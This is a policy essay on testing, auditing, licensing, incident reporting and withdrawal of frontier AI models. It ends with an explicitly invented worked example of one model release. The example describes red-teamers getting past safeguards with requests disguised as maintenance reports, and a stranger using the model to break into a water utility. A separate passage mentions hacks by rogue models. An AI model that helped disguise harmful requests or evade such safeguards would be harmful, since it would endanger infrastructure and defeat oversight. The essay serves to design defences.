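The computing power used to train a model is a rough guide to what it can do and a worse guide to the damage it might cause. A small model trained on virus research could be more dangerous than a large one trained on novels. Training compute is still a sensible first filter, because a regulator can check it before the model exists. The results of tests for dangerous abilities can then determine how much further scrutiny the model needs. The NSA's hacking test works roughly like this, though outsiders cannot see its threshold.

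The definition of severity matters as much as the filter. The draft counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The military's safety standard sets the threshold at one death or a $10 million loss, and civil aviation sets it at two deaths. A failure that could kill 40 people would therefore be catastrophic under either of those standards but not under the draft.

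### Accredited assessors

European notified bodies need government approval, which assumes an agreed standard for what a competent assessor should know. The White House accord has no such standard. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai's company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

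The House draft would license organisations to verify AI models. An applicant would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. A verifier would lose its licence if it stopped being independent, if technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough.

Licensing audit firms before their methods are proven could give weak audits official approval. But waiting for good methods would let AI companies choose auditors on their own terms. Auditors can already do some useful work, such as checking whether a company follows its own framework. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time. For example, an auditor who arrives in June can't reconstruct a safety meeting from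 March that nobody wrote down.

Payment is the harder problem, because an auditor who depends on a company for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat by assigning pollution auditors to factories at random, paying them from a central fund and rechecking some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI auditors could work the same way if companies paid a levy and a public office chose the auditor. The main difficulty is rechecking, because a judgement about a model's safety is much harder to repeat than a smoke measurement.

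### A declared purpose

According to Tamponi and colleagues, the EU code of practice leaves robustness as underspecified as the AI Act does. They point out that a self-driving car needs protection from deliberate attacks, while an epidemiologist's forecasting model may not. Certification normally starts from what a product is for, but the same frontier model might be used for both tasks.

This is the most serious of the general objections, because no test can cover an unlimited range of uses. But a developer can make limited claims about what its model will not do. For example, testers can try to disprove the claim that the model won't help a stranger break into a power company, even though they can't test the claim that the model is safe. A company that builds a lift-repair assistant on the same model would declare its product's purpose and test the product for that purpose.

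The limited claims leave out harms that nobody thought to list. The list would therefore need regular updates from incident reports.

### Changes approved in advance

The FDA's change plans work because a device maker can describe its future changes. Frontier developers change their models constantly, so they need similar plans even more. But they often don't know in advance what a change will do. For example, training a model to write better software may also make it better at hacking.

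A plan could instead let the developer update the model freely, provided that the model's scores on certain dangerous tasks stayed within agreed limits. In a related provision, the House draft would require an auditor to tell the director within seven days if new abilities or changes to a model had invalidated an earlier finding, and the director could order an extra audit after a substantial change. This is a simple form of expiring evidence. It depends on the auditor noticing these developments, so the contract should give the auditor every new version before customers get it.

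### Incident reports and withdrawal

Civilian regulators learn from accidents and can pull a dangerous product from sale. The House draft would adopt the first practice by requiring developers to report stolen parameters, failed safeguards or loss of control of a model within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The European Union has adopted both practices, and its AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. American lawmakers have proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" in response to hacks by rogue models, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

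A faulty model is easier to withdraw than a car if it runs only on the maker's computers, because the maker can restore the previous version within hours. Withdrawal is impossible if the maker has published the parameters and thousands of people have copied them. Withdrawing a model can also conflict with the White House memorandum that forbids suppliers from disabling AI that American troops depend on. The military could keep a separate copy and decide for itself when to stop using it, but that copy would have the same fault.

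### Harms without a failure rate

Testers can count how often a camera misses people, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. This causes trouble even for rules without a number in them. The House draft calls a risk acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The break-even probability is

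**$20 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 2%**

If one expert puts the probability at 0.1% and another at 10%, the model passes easily by the first estimate and fails badly by the second. The rule also lets a more profitable model carry more risk, even if the people who might die get none of the profit.

If 3,000 varied attempts to get past a model's safeguards all fail, testers can be 95% confident that similar attempts would succeed at most about 0.1% of the time. But at that rate, 10,000 real attempts a year would still produce about ten successes, and a clever attacker would look for a method the testers hadn't tried. Such figures are better for comparing two versions of a model than for proving that either is safe.

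Khlaaf and Myers West want foundation models in defense and critical systems to meet the same risk thresholds as any other technology. This is reasonable for a bounded job. A power station shouldn't use a language model to control a valve if nobody can show that it does so reliably enough. But no existing threshold fits a worldwide release, and somebody has to decide with incomplete evidence.

### Secret results

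Oversight that borrows from the military could also adopt its secrecy. The federal testing framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked the president to release it. In their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that some parts may need to stay secret but warn that rules known only to the largest companies put smaller ones at a disadvantage. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

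Some secrecy is necessary, because attackers could copy successful attacks from a published list, and a published test would soon become useless. Neither reason applies to the rules, so the government could publish what it measures, who decides, the pass mark and whether each model passed, and keep only the test questions and attack methods secret.

### What it would cost

A review by 40 specialists working for 30 days at $2,000 a day each would cost $2.4 million. If the six companies in the accord each released a major model every two months, reviewing all 36 releases would cost about $86 million a year, more than eight times CAISSI's budget.

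Six reviews a year would cost one developer $14.4 million, or about 3% of revenue for the smallest company that the House draft's audits cover. A company that size could afford this, but a start-up with $20 million in revenue couldn't. Desai makes a similar point and wants requirements to match the risk. The main shortage may be of specialists who can attack a frontier model, because they can usually earn more by building one.

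Waiting a month for a model that helps doctors or repairs security flaws also does harm, which is a good reason to limit the full review to models with new dangerous abilities.

### One release from start to finish

Suppose a company has built a model that can write software and operate a computer for hours. The procedure below combines the methods above. Nobody has tried the full procedure, and all the results are invented.

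| Days | Step | Taken from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company lists the uses it expects and makes testable claims about what the model won't do | Civilian practice |
| 2–3 | A public office measures dangerous abilities with hidden tasks | Defense, with aviation's scaling |
| 4 | The office assigns a licensed assessor, paid from a levy | Civilian practice |
| 5–18 | Assessors attack the safeguards with full access and intelligence briefings, and run a trial with ordinary users | Defense |
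| 19–24 | The company repairs what they found, and they test it again | Defense |
| 25–30 | An executive and a public official sign | Defense |

The company claims, among other things, that the model won't help a stranger break into an electric utility. The office gives the model 2,000 hidden hacking tasks on the office's own computers, and it solves 1,100, or 55%. The last model to go through a full review solved 30%. A score above 50% requires another full review, so the review continues. If the model had scored 32%, the company could have released it on day 4.

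The assessor's first team, with no special knowledge, gets past the safeguards in three of 600 attempts, or 0.5%, a result that on its own would make the model look safe. The second team, which has studied the safeguards and knows how foreign hackers work, finds that a request disguised as a maintenance report succeeds 70% of the time.

For the user trial, 40 junior programmers try to break into a copy of a power company's network. Half of them have the model with its safeguards removed, to measure how much it could help attackers if the safeguards failed. Nine of those 20 succeed, compared with three of the 20 without the model. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in twelve. The assessor reports that the model probably helps, but that confirming it would take a larger trial.

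The company retrains its filter. The assessor then makes 300 new attempts with disguised requests, and all of them fail. This shows with 95% confidence that such requests now succeed at most 1% of the time, but the test provides little evidence about other tricks.

On day 28, the executive signs a statement that the evidence is complete. The official accepts the residual risk on the condition that, for the first 90 days, only customers whose identity the company has checked may let the model operate a computer.

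The company may update the model without another review if the known attacks still fail and the updated model's score on the hidden tasks stays within five points of 55%, the score of the version the assessor examined. The first update scores 58% and goes ahead. The second scores 62%, which is only four points above the first update but seven above the examined version, so it goes back to day 2. If each update were compared only with the previous one, the company could reach 90% in small steps without another review.

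Four months after the release, a customer finds that a stranger has used the model to enter a water utility's control system. People could be hurt, so the company reports it within 24 hours. The office orders the company to restore the previous version, which takes an afternoon. The army runs its own copy, which the company can't change, so the army's testers have to decide separately what to do.

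If the company had instead published the model's parameters, the office could not have withdrawn the model, and anyone could have removed its safeguards. The 300 failed attacks would have been almost irrelevant on day 28, and the official would have had to base the decision mainly on the programmers' trial.
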